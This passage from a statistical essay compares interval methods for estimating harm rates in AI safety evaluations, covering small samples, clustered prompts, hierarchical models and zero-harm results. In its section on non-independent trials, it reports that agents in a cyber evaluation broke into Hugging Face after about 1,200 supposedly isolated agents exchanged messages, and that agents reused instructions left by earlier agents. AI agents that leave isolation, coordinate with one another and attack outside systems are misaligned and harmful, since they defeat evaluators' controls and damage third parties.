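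In this paired setting, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods tested contained the true value much less often than claimed when there were few questions. The paired Bayesian method did well. It drew 10,000 combinations of success rates and correlation from the prior and weighted each by how well it fit the results. A simpler Bayesian method that ignored the pairing was also reasonable, though its intervals were generally worse.

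*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) proposes Bayesian estimates for ranking language models and cites Bowyer and colleagues as showing that uniform priors "yield well-calibrated credible intervals" in small evaluations. It doesn't mention that Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in their main simulation from the same uniform prior, which greatly changes what the result shows.

### Why the Bayesian interval was bound to pass

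If the true rates are drawn from the analyst's prior and the model for the data is correct, a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage, averaged over that prior. This holds for any prior and any number of trials.

Let C(k) be the credible interval that the analyst reports after seeing k harmful outcomes. By definition, it holds 95% of the posterior probability, whatever k is:

P(θ is in C(k) | k) = 0.95

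Now imagine drawing a rate θ from the prior, running an evaluation at that rate, calculating the interval, and repeating the whole process many times. The share of intervals that contain their own θ is the coverage averaged over the prior. We can calculate the same share by first grouping the repetitions according to their count k:

average coverage = Σ P(k) × P(θ is in C(k) | k) = Σ P(k) × 0.95 = 0.95

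The last step works because the probabilities P(k) add up to 1.

The Bayesian interval's good coverage in the main simulation was mathematically guaranteed, apart from simulation noise, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. The result confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show how the method would perform on real evaluations, where true rates aren't drawn from a uniform distribution. The paired Bayesian method had the same advantage, since the simulation drew both the success rates and the correlation from the method's prior. Only the error from using a finite number of draws could affect its average coverage.

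The theorem does not guarantee coverage for the frequentist methods, so the 92.5% figure for the normal approximation, averaged over evenly spread true rates, is an empirical finding. Wilson's good performance is arguably more informative than the Bayesian interval's, because nothing guaranteed it in advance.

A uniform distribution is also a poor stand-in for harm rates. Only 1% of its draws are below 1%, so a set of 100 true rates would include one such rate on average. The chance that any of the 100 is below 0.1% is about one in ten. The simulation therefore barely tests the intervals at the low rates that matter most in safety evaluations.

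### Priors that don't match

Bowyer and colleagues tested this problem in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from three other distributions: Beta(10, 10), centred on 50%; Beta(100, 20), centred on about 83%; and Beta(20, 100), centred on about 17%. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this effect shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage was generally no lower than the normal approximation's and often better, especially in small samples.

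They also fixed the true success rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 datasets for each, which is closer to how a frequentist would test an interval. The results were much the same. For 100 questions and a success rate of 95%, the exact coverage is 87.7% for the normal approximation and 96.6% for the uniform-prior interval. This is evidence for the Bayesian method, because the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage when the true rate is fixed.

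But the rates in these tests are well above those in many safety evaluations. The lowest of the three distributions has a mean of 17% and a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. The lowest fixed harm rate in the appendix is 5%, which corresponds by symmetry to the fixed success rate of 95%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran independent simulations that went a little lower, with 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%. He also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth. On the synthetic yes-or-no data, the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, had the best combination of width and coverage. He recommends Wilson because he prefers a frequentist method for consistency. He found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere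 and strongly advises against them with fewer than 100 observations.

For paired comparisons, Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues. An adjusted normal-approximation interval published by Bonett and Price in 2012 had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method, controlled false positives better, and ran much faster. Its coverage stayed at or above 90% in all of his scenarios. The Bayesian method also performed worse beyond about 125 questions. This may be a computational problem, since with more data, fewer of the 10,000 draws from the prior fall near the values that explain the results. Either way, his results suggest that Bayesian methods did better in the paired setting partly because of which frequentist methods they were compared with.

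*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that offers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for yes-or-no scores and bootstrap intervals for other kinds. Chandrahas warns that the first two assume independent results. He checked the bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets, which is enough to detect a gross error in coverage but not a moderate one. Measured coverage then has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so 92.5% would be hard to distinguish from 95%.

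### Coverage at low harm rates

We can calculate the coverage at a fixed true rate without simulation. For each possible count from 0 to 520, we calculate the interval and check whether it contains the true rate. The coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate.

Take 520 independent trials and a true harm rate of 0.1%. The probability of no harmful outputs is 59.4%, the probability of one is 30.9%, and the probability of two is 8.0%. Three or more have a probability of 1.6%. The four methods then give the following results:

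- The normal-approximation interval has zero width when there are no harmful outputs, so it misses in those 59.4% of repetitions. It also misses in the very rare cases with five or more. Its coverage is 40.5%.
- The Wilson interval contains 0.1% when there are no harmful outputs or one. With two, its lower limit is 0.106%, which just excludes the true rate. Its coverage is 90.4%.
- The uniform-prior equal-tailed interval succeeds and fails on exactly the same counts. With two harmful outputs, its lower limit is 0.119%, and its coverage is also 90.4%.
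- The Clopper-Pearson interval still contains 0.1% when there are two harmful outputs, because its lower limit is then 0.047%. Its coverage is 98.4%.

The percentile bootstrap has 40.4% coverage here, almost the same as the normal approximation's and for the same reason. The table gives coverage at other rates, all with 520 trials and a nominal level of 95%.

| True harm rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Uniform prior, equal-tailed | Clopper-Pearson |
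|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 2.1% | 97.9% | 0% | 97.9% |
| 0.1% | 40.5% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| 0.5% | 92.5% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| 5% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 95.6% |

The normal approximation is fine at a true rate of 5%, where the expected count is 26. At lower rates it is unreliable, and its coverage doesn't improve steadily as harm becomes more common. Coverage is 92.5% at a true rate of 0.5% but only 88.5% at 1%, because a small change in the true rate can change which counts give intervals that contain it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* calls this behaviour erratic and advises against the interval for general use.

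Wilson coverage also drops at some true rates that the table doesn't show. Just below a true rate of 0.034%, the interval contains the true rate only when there are no harmful outputs, so its coverage falls to about 84%. Still, *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) reports that Wilson coverage never falls to zero and is slightly above the nominal level on average. That paper recommends Clopper-Pearson only when being conservative is essential, which it could well be in a safety evaluation.

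For safety, the direction in which an interval misses also matters. At a true rate of 1%, the normal-approximation interval lies entirely below the true rate in 10.8% of repetitions and entirely above it in 0.7%, so nearly all its misses make the model look safer than it is. The Wilson interval mostly misses in the other direction, lying entirely below the true rate in 0.5% of repetitions and entirely above it in 3.9%. At a true rate of 0.1%, all misses by the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals overstate the harm rate.

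Two-sided coverage hides this difference because it adds the two kinds of error together. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) plots coverage for one side at a time and notes that the Wilson interval looks better in the more usual two-sided plots. The Wilson interval's errors are unbalanced, while the Jeffreys interval doesn't show the same trend.

### An interval that can never be right

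The 0% in the table looks like a mistake, but it follows directly from the way an equal-tailed interval is constructed. Under the Beta(1, 521) posterior for a clean result, the probability that the harm rate is below θ is

1 − (1 − θ)⁵²¹

The posterior is highest at zero, but the equal-tailed interval still removes the lowest 2.5% of it. Setting the expression to 0.025 gives a lower limit of

1 − 0.975^(1/521) ≈ 0.0000486, or 0.00486%

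Every larger count gives a higher lower limit. If the true rate is 0.004%, no possible result of the evaluation produces an interval that contains it. A model with that rate would give about 40 harmful responses in a million such requests, so a rate this low could matter in practice.

The average-coverage theorem still holds. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the harm rate is below 0.00486% is only 0.00486%, so these failures barely affect the average, and slightly higher coverage at other rates offsets them.

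This failure is less dangerous than the normal approximation's because the interval errs by setting its lower limit too high. Its upper limit after a clean result is 0.71%, far above the true rate, so it would not mislead an evaluator who wants to know how bad the model could be. However, someone who relied on the lower limit would wrongly conclude that the model's harm rate is at least 0.00486%.

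The remedy is a one-sided interval, which starts at zero and removes the whole 5% from the upper end. After a clean result, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/521) ≈ 0.00573, or 0.57%

Every one-sided interval includes zero, and the smallest possible upper limit is 0.57%, close to the 3/520 given by the rule of three. Coverage is therefore 100% at any true rate below 0.57%. It is 96.6% at a rate of 1% and 96.3% at 5%. Just above 0.57%, coverage is 94.97%, because the interval from a test with no harmful results no longer contains the true rate. Coverage falls slightly below 95% there because the uniform prior has the effect of adding one trial with no harmful result. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit doesn't add that trial, and its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95%.

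A one-sided interval gives no lower limit, so evaluators can't use it to show that a model's harm rate is above some threshold. One alternative is the highest-density interval, which contains the rates with the greatest posterior density instead of cutting equal probability from both ends. After a clean result it is identical to the one-sided interval, and after most other results it has two meaningful limits. With 520 trials, its coverage is 97.9% at a true rate of 0.004% and 98.4% at 0.1%.

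*Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) compares methods at 100 trials and finds that the highest-density interval keeps its coverage when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval's coverage sometimes drops. It is also shorter than the Wilson interval when the estimate is near 0% or 100%. Another fix is to keep the equal-tailed interval but set its lower limit to zero after a clean result. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* uses this version of the Jeffreys interval. The 0% coverage therefore comes from the equal-tailed cut, and Bayesians can avoid it without changing their prior.

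### Calibrated at every rate, or on average

Frequentists and Bayesians can mean different things when they call an interval calibrated. For a frequentist, a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage at every possible true rate. Clopper-Pearson meets this standard, and Wilson usually comes close. To meet it, an interval must often have coverage above 95%. With 520 trials there are only 521 possible results, so coverage jumps whenever a small change in the true rate moves it into or out of the interval for one of those results. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) notes that these jumps make it impossible to construct an interval with exactly 95% coverage at every rate.

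For a Bayesian, the natural standard is average coverage over the prior. This can equal 95% exactly, despite the jumps in coverage, because high coverage at some rates offsets low coverage at others. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* combines the two standards. It starts with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which it describes as unnecessarily conservative, and narrows it using mean coverage over a prior as the criterion.

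Average calibration is useful only if the prior resembles the rates that evaluators encounter. Suppose an institute tests many models whose true harm rates are spread evenly between 0% and 0.1%, with 520 independent trials each. Averaged over those models, the 95% uniform-prior equal-tailed interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time, Wilson about 94% and Clopper-Pearson about 99%. If the institute published 200 of the Bayesian intervals, it could expect about 174 to contain the true rate, instead of the 190 implied by the 95% level.

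A prior spread evenly between 0% and 0.1% would restore the average to exactly 95%, but the institute would need some reason to believe in that range before seeing the results. If one model had a harm rate of 1%, its interval could never contain the true rate, however many harmful outputs the evaluators found. The Clopper-Pearson interval would still have 97.7% coverage for that model, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the other models' harm rates.

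## What happens when test results are not independent?

The coverage figures for AdvBench assume 520 independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one trial doesn't change the probability of harm in another. Many safety evaluations don't meet this assumption. Benchmark designers often write prompts in families, such as one harmful request translated into ten languages, or ten requests that use the same trick to avoid a refusal. Evaluators sample several outputs for the same prompt. Agents sometimes share information, as when AISI's agents used instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

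In all these cases the results come in clusters, groups of trials whose outcomes tend to agree. A model that falls for a trick once will probably fall for it again, so ten prompts that use the trick carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. An analyst who counts them as ten independent trials will usually get an error bar that is too narrow.

### Clustered standard errors

Suppose the 400 prompts that produced 12 harmful responses consisted of 40 families of ten. The ordinary standard error is 0.85 percentage points, no matter which families the harmful responses came from. For prompts written in related groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. The analyst adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each family, squares each family's total, and combines the squares:

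clustered standard error = √( Σ over families (Σ within family (score − mean))² ) / n

Deviations in opposite directions cancel within a family, while deviations in the same direction build up. Here the mean is 0.03, so a family with h harmful responses in ten has a total deviation of h − 0.3. The result depends on where the 12 harmful responses fell:

one in each of 12 families: √(12 × 0.7² + 28 × 0.3²) / 400 ≈ 0.0072, or 0.72 points

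six in each of two families: √(2 × 5.7² + 38 × 0.3²) / 400 ≈ 0.0207, or 2.07 points

The estimated harm rate is 3.0% either way. But if only two families were affected, the 95% interval runs from below zero to 7.1%. The impossible lower limit is a sign that two affected families are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each maths problem in several languages. The last two columns below follow from his ratios.

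| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Actual coverage of an ordinary 95% interval | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 48% | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 70% | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 93% | about 2,890 |

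On DROP, an ordinary 95% interval would miss the true score about half the time, even though the benchmark has nearly ten thousand questions. DROP and MGSM measure capabilities, and how much too narrow the interval is may be different for harm rates. But a safety benchmark that translates each request into ten languages has the same structure as MGSM.

### Effective sample size

The size of the correction depends on the size of the clusters and on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. This correlation is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

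Let each outcome have variance p(1 − p), and let every cluster contain m trials. The variance of a cluster's total then includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Adding these up over all clusters and dividing by n² gives

Var(estimate) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect, and it equals n when ρ is 0 and the number of clusters when ρ is 1. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and 50 outputs for each, ρ is 0.47 and the design effect is 23.9. The 10,000 outputs therefore carry about as much information about the superpopulation as 418 independent ones.

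ρ cannot be inferred from an average score. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises Keller and colleagues' evaluation guidance, NIST AI 800-3. It compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but varied more from question to question, than they did when judging whether logical arguments are valid. The table problems therefore have the higher ρ, and repeating them adds less information.

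*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measured ρ directly, with 64 attempts at each question. It was about 0.70 on FRAMES, a test of retrieving and combining facts, and 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. At those values, five attempts at one question give as much information as about 1.3 independent attempts at different questions in the first case and about 2.3 in the second.

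Sampling several outputs per prompt causes a further problem when developers report only a count of prompts. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts, with five outputs sampled for each. That is 1.2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 3.1% if the prompts are independent. Readers can't calculate the rate per output from this count. If one harmful output was enough to count against a prompt, the 1,640 outputs included between 4 and 20 harmful ones, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

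Readers can't work out ρ either. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful output, ρ is close to zero and the effective sample size is close to 1,640. If each produced five, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 328. Publishing the number of harmful outputs for each prompt would have answered both questions.

### Twelve hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

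An analyst who treated the 1,200 agents as independent trials would report a rate of 58.3%, with a standard error of √(0.583 × 0.417 / 1,200), or 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 55.5% to 61.1%. But the agents were communicating, and whether one joined could depend on what others had written. The 58.3% may therefore be the size of a single event, in which case the narrow interval overstates how precisely the rate is known.

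Even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent precision. With 1,200 agents in one cluster and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 121 and the effective sample size is about ten. Adding agents to the cluster would hardly help, because its effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

The clustered standard error doesn't help when all the trials belong to one cluster, because their deviations from the mean add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. If we instead count the whole run as one trial that ended in an attack, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 in 1 extends from 2.5% to 100%. To learn how often groups of agents attack, evaluators would need to run many groups that cannot communicate with each other.

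### A clean result from 52 families

Clustering distorts error bars most when an evaluation finds no harm. Suppose a benchmark the size of AdvBench has 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, and the model's overall harm rate is 0.1%. If the trials were independent, the chance of finding no harm would be about 59%, as before.

The beta-binomial model allows for correlation within families. Each family has its own harm probability, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and the prompts in a family are independent once that probability is fixed. The overall harm rate is a/(a + b), and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For a rate of 0.1% and ρ = 0.5, the parameters are a = 0.001 and b = 0.999. The probability that all ten prompts in a family are harmless is

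(b/(a + b)) × ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + 9)/(a + b + 9)) ≈ 0.99707

The chance that all 52 families are clean is 0.99707⁵², or about 86%. The total amount of harm is the same as before, but fewer families contain it. About 0.3% of families produce at least one harmful output in ten prompts, compared with 1.0% when the trials are independent, so a sample of 52 is more likely to include none of them.

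| ρ within families | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean result at a 0.1% harm rate | At a 1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 69% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 86% | 22% |
| 1 | 52 | 95% | 59% |

The last column matters most for a deployment decision. At ρ = 0.5, a model with a harm rate of 1% would pass more than one time in five, compared with about one in 190 if the results were independent. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep this chance below 5%, but states that the trials must be approximately independent. With families of ten and ρ = 0.5, keeping it below 5% would take just over 100 families, or more than a thousand prompts.

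The effective sample size is only a rough guide. At ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size is 95, and 95 independent trials at a 0.1% rate would be clean 91% of the time, not 86%. The design effect gives the right variance for the estimate, but two distributions with the same variance can have different probabilities of a zero count. Calculating with the full model is safer for a clean result.

When an evaluation finds some harm, analysts can see whether it is concentrated in a few families, and they can estimate ρ. When it finds no harmful outputs, every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too. Fitting the beta-binomial model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, can't estimate ρ either. The best-fitting harm rate is zero, and at that rate every value of ρ gives a 100% probability of no harmful outputs.

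The value of ρ therefore has to come from outside the run. The best source is probably the results of an earlier model that failed on some of the same families. The FRAMES and GAIA figures are a weaker guide because they describe correct answers to repeated attempts at one question, not harmful responses to related prompts. Without a good source, evaluators can report the result for several values of ρ, as in the table.

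### Building the clusters into the model

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, describes each level of clustering explicitly. For the 52 families, a Bayesian version has three steps.

The first describes the outputs. The number of harmful outputs in family j, out of ten, follows a binomial distribution with that family's own harm probability θⱼ:

kⱼ ~ Binomial(10, θⱼ)

The next connects the families. Analysts usually work with log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A harm rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Each family's log-odds equal a shared average μ plus a deviation, whose typical size is σ:

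log(θⱼ/(1 − θⱼ)) = μ + σzⱼ, with zⱼ ~ Normal(0, 1)

Finally, the analyst chooses priors for μ and σ. If the evaluators also sampled several outputs per prompt, or grouped the families into domains such as hacking and weapons, each extra level would have its own deviations and σ. The posterior usually has no formula, so software draws thousands of samples from it.

The shared distribution produces partial pooling, which means that each family's estimate combines its own results with those of the others. The arithmetic is simplest in the beta-binomial version. Suppose the results from all the families suggest that their harm probabilities follow a Beta(0.2, 9.8) distribution, which has a mean of 2%. A family with three harmful outputs in ten then has an estimated rate of (0.2 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 16%, instead of the 30% observed. A family with no harmful outputs in ten has an estimated rate of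 1% instead of zero. With 30 harmful outputs in 100, the estimate would be 27%, because a family's estimate depends less on the other families when it has more data of its own.

The estimates move by an amount that depends on σ. When σ is zero, all families share one harm probability and the model pools them completely. When σ is very large, the model estimates each family almost separately. The data determine σ if there are many families and enough harmful outputs. Otherwise, its prior has a large influence.

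Published priors for σ differ widely. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from AISI, uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 for the differences between domains, which has a median of about 0.07. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a series of experiments on AI-written explanations, uses a prior with much heavier tails and a median of about 1.9 for the differences between test items. If a typical family has a harm rate of 0.1%, a family one standard deviation worse has a rate of 0.107% when σ is 0.07 and about 0.67% when σ is 1.9.

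Analysts can also mistake the influence of a prior for evidence about ρ. A Bayesian model will return a posterior for ρ even after a clean result, but that posterior depends heavily on the prior for the harm rate. With a uniform prior between 0% and 100%, a clean result from the 52 families is almost ten times as probable at ρ = 1 as at ρ = 0 (1/53 against 1/521), so the posterior shifts strongly towards high correlation. With a uniform prior between 0% and 0.01%, the ratio is only 1.02. The shift occurs under the first prior because it treats high harm rates as plausible.

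### HiBayES in use

Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES for evaluations with nested data and few results, sometimes fewer than 20 per evaluation. In one demonstration, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated accuracy was 47% for coding, with a 95% credible interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. A simple average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead put overall performance midway between the two domains.

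The midpoint is sensible if the target quantity gives both domains equal weight, but 78% is the right answer for a user whose questions come in the benchmark's proportions. Two domains also give the model very little information about how much domains differ in general.

Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional standard errors make the results look too certain, because they are much narrower than the hierarchical model's 95% intervals. That comparison is unfair, because one standard error either side of an estimate gives only about a 68% interval. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives conventional 95% intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost exactly the same as the hierarchical model's. In a further comparison, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, the hierarchical model and conventional tests gave similar differences. With more than a thousand questions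 per domain, partial pooling hardly moves the estimates.

The default settings may not suit a safety evaluation. The prior for the overall log-odds has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is reasonable for a benchmark on which models score 30% or 80%. For a harm rate, however, this prior implies a probability of only about two in a million that the rate is below 1%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before the analysis, which would show that it almost rules out such low rates.

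Their rule for comparing two models is riskier. They call two models equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an old model gave 50 harmful outputs in 5,000 trials and a new model gave 1 in 20. With uniform priors, the intervals are about 0.75% to 1.3% and 0.3% to 21%. Under this rule, the models count as equivalent, although the new one's harm rate could easily be ten times as high. Small evaluations make the rule easier to satisfy because they produce wide intervals.

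The case for a hierarchical model is stronger in agent evaluations, where each result is expensive. UK AISI's summary, *HiBayES*, describes four models that always solved some GAIA tasks and never solved others. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one, as we would expect if success rates vary between tasks of the same difficulty level. Refusals often follow the same all-or-nothing pattern.

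*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two ignored the groups and gave biased estimates of performance, which could make models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

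Stable estimates are useful when each run costs hundreds of dollars, but they can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong. The comparison also didn't include a hierarchical model without priors, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from modelling the clusters and how much from using Bayesian methods.

### Hierarchical models without priors

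Frequentists have used hierarchical models for decades, usually calling them mixed models. Mixed models have the same levels and partial pooling as the Bayesian version, but the analyst estimates μ and σ from the data, usually by maximum likelihood, and gives them no priors. Luettgau and colleagues include this option in their flowchart and recommend the Bayesian version to analysts who want to use prior knowledge.

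Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. This gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy over the wider population of questions, but running each question several times narrows the interval, and the mixed model narrows it further. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not over the wider population.

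A mixed model gives more precise estimates but makes more assumptions about the data. If the deviations between questions don't follow the assumed distribution, the model's intervals may be too narrow. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the results, which can also reveal faults in the benchmark. In the NIST analysis, the difficulty labels that question writers assigned had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models.

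Safety researchers already use these models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt its own deviation when analysing repeated runs of BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench. Its 95% intervals use the normal approximation on the log-odds scale. A rate of zero has no finite value on that scale, so the same method would give no usable interval if a test found no harmful responses. A Bayesian prior on μ keeps the estimate finite, but how low it goes then depends heavily on the prior.

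### When there are only a few clusters

Clustered standard errors rely on having many families. A common correction replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which is 2.01 for 52 families of equal size but 2.78 for five. Clustered standard errors require no model of how outcomes vary within a family, so they are a good choice when there are many families and evaluators need only an overall rate.

A frequentist mixed model can do more with the same data, including estimating a rate for each family, but its estimate of σ may be far off. With five families of ten normally distributed scores and a true ρ of 0.1, the usual estimate of the variance between families is zero about a quarter of the time. The analysis then treats all 50 scores as independent, and the standard error is roughly a quarter too small, possibly with no warning from the software.

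In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) apply a frequentist hierarchical model to 30 tasks. They fit mixtures of Beta distributions by maximum likelihood and use them to predict results over many more attempts than they observed, including the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For harmful requests, this would be the chance that a persistent user eventually gets an answer. With five attempts at each task and a horizon of 60 attempts, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

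For all 20 models and all three quantities tested, these intervals contained the reference value, which came from 80 attempts per task. The intervals allow for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but the reference value used the same 30 tasks, so it was easier to contain than the rate over a wider population of tasks.

With few clusters, a Bayesian model has the advantage of averaging over plausible values of σ instead of relying on one estimate. It can therefore allow for differences between families even when the five tested give similar results. How much it allows for them depends on the prior, and results from earlier evaluations are the best justification for choosing one. Under the half-normal prior with scale 0.1, five families with similar results would leave σ close to zero, and the Bayesian interval could understate the uncertainty as much as the frequentist one. With a single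 cluster, as in the Hugging Face attack, the data contain almost no information about variation between clusters, so the posterior for σ is essentially the prior.

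## What does a test with no harmful outputs show?

A test with no harmful outputs is stronger evidence against high harm rates when it has more independent trials. We again assume that all 520 AdvBench trials are independent and share one harm rate, θ.

### The highest rate that survives

The chance of a clean result is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which falls as θ rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

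(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 520 trials produces a harmful output, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in 520 trials would be below 5%. A rate of 0.57% would still mean about 5,700 harmful responses in a million such requests. The same calculation for 2,100 trials, the size of the largest benchmark that Kaur reviews, gives a limit of 0.14%.

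Taking logarithms of both sides gives −n ln(1 − θ) = 2.996. When θ is small, −ln(1 − θ) is almost equal to θ, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which needs no calculator. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) notes that the rule is tolerably accurate even for 20 patients, where it gives 15% and the exact limit is 14%.

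They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. A higher limit from a smaller series doesn't mean the operation was more dangerous. Likewise, a model that passes 2,100 prompts gets a lower limit than one that passes 520 because evaluators tested it more, and the lower limit isn't evidence that it is safer.

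The 0.57% limit is one-sided. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result runs from zero to 0.71%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the method because its lower limit is often zero when harm is rare. After a clean test, the lower limit is zero however many trials were run, so the result is compatible with both a perfectly safe model and one that fails on 0.5% of requests.

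A single harmful output in 520 trials raises the upper limit from 0.57% to 0.91%. Evaluators would have had to plan for about 825 trials to report a limit of 0.57% despite one harmful output. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by reinforcement learning, showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do.

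### Why the Bayesian limit is almost the same

For 520 clean trials, the one-sided limit from the uniform prior is 0.573%, while the frequentist formula gives 0.574%.

The frequentist and Bayesian upper limits nearly agree because the likelihood, (1 − θ)⁵²⁰, falls almost exponentially as the harm rate θ rises. Under a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to this likelihood, so both limits can be read from the same curve. The frequentist limit is the rate at which the curve has fallen to 5% of its height at zero, and the Bayesian limit is the rate beyond which 5% of the area under the curve remains. On an exact exponential curve, these two rates are equal, because the share of the area beyond any point equals the height at that point divided by the height at zero.

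The two limits still mean different things, as confidence and credible intervals do. Their agreement also depends on the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other priors that statisticians call noninformative can give much lower limits.

### An upper limit is a poor estimate

People who need a single number for a later calculation sometimes use the upper limit because they consider it conservative. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem because of a case where the upper limit was not conservative. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the colleagues, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000.

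The disorder affects about one newborn in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were 3/13,000, the probability that Casey had it would be about 2%. The posterior mean of the false-positive rate, which drew on expert opinion as well as the 13,000 results, was 1/14,000, and using it raises the probability to about 5%. The supposedly conservative figure of 3/13,000 therefore made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, an evaluator who used the rule of three for the false-alarm rate of a harm classifier could underestimate the probability that a flagged output is harmful.

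*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that the pessimism of upper limits compounds when analysts combine several of them. Suppose a model passes 520 prompts in each of ten harm categories. The ten upper limits average 0.57%, but a model with that harm rate in every category would pass all 5,200 prompts only about once in ten trillion evaluations. Applying the formula to all 5,200 trials gives an upper limit of 0.058% for the average rate across the categories.

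### Three questions about one clean result

| Question | Answer for 0 in 520 | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm rates does the result rule out? | Rates above 0.57% | A confidence level, here 95% |
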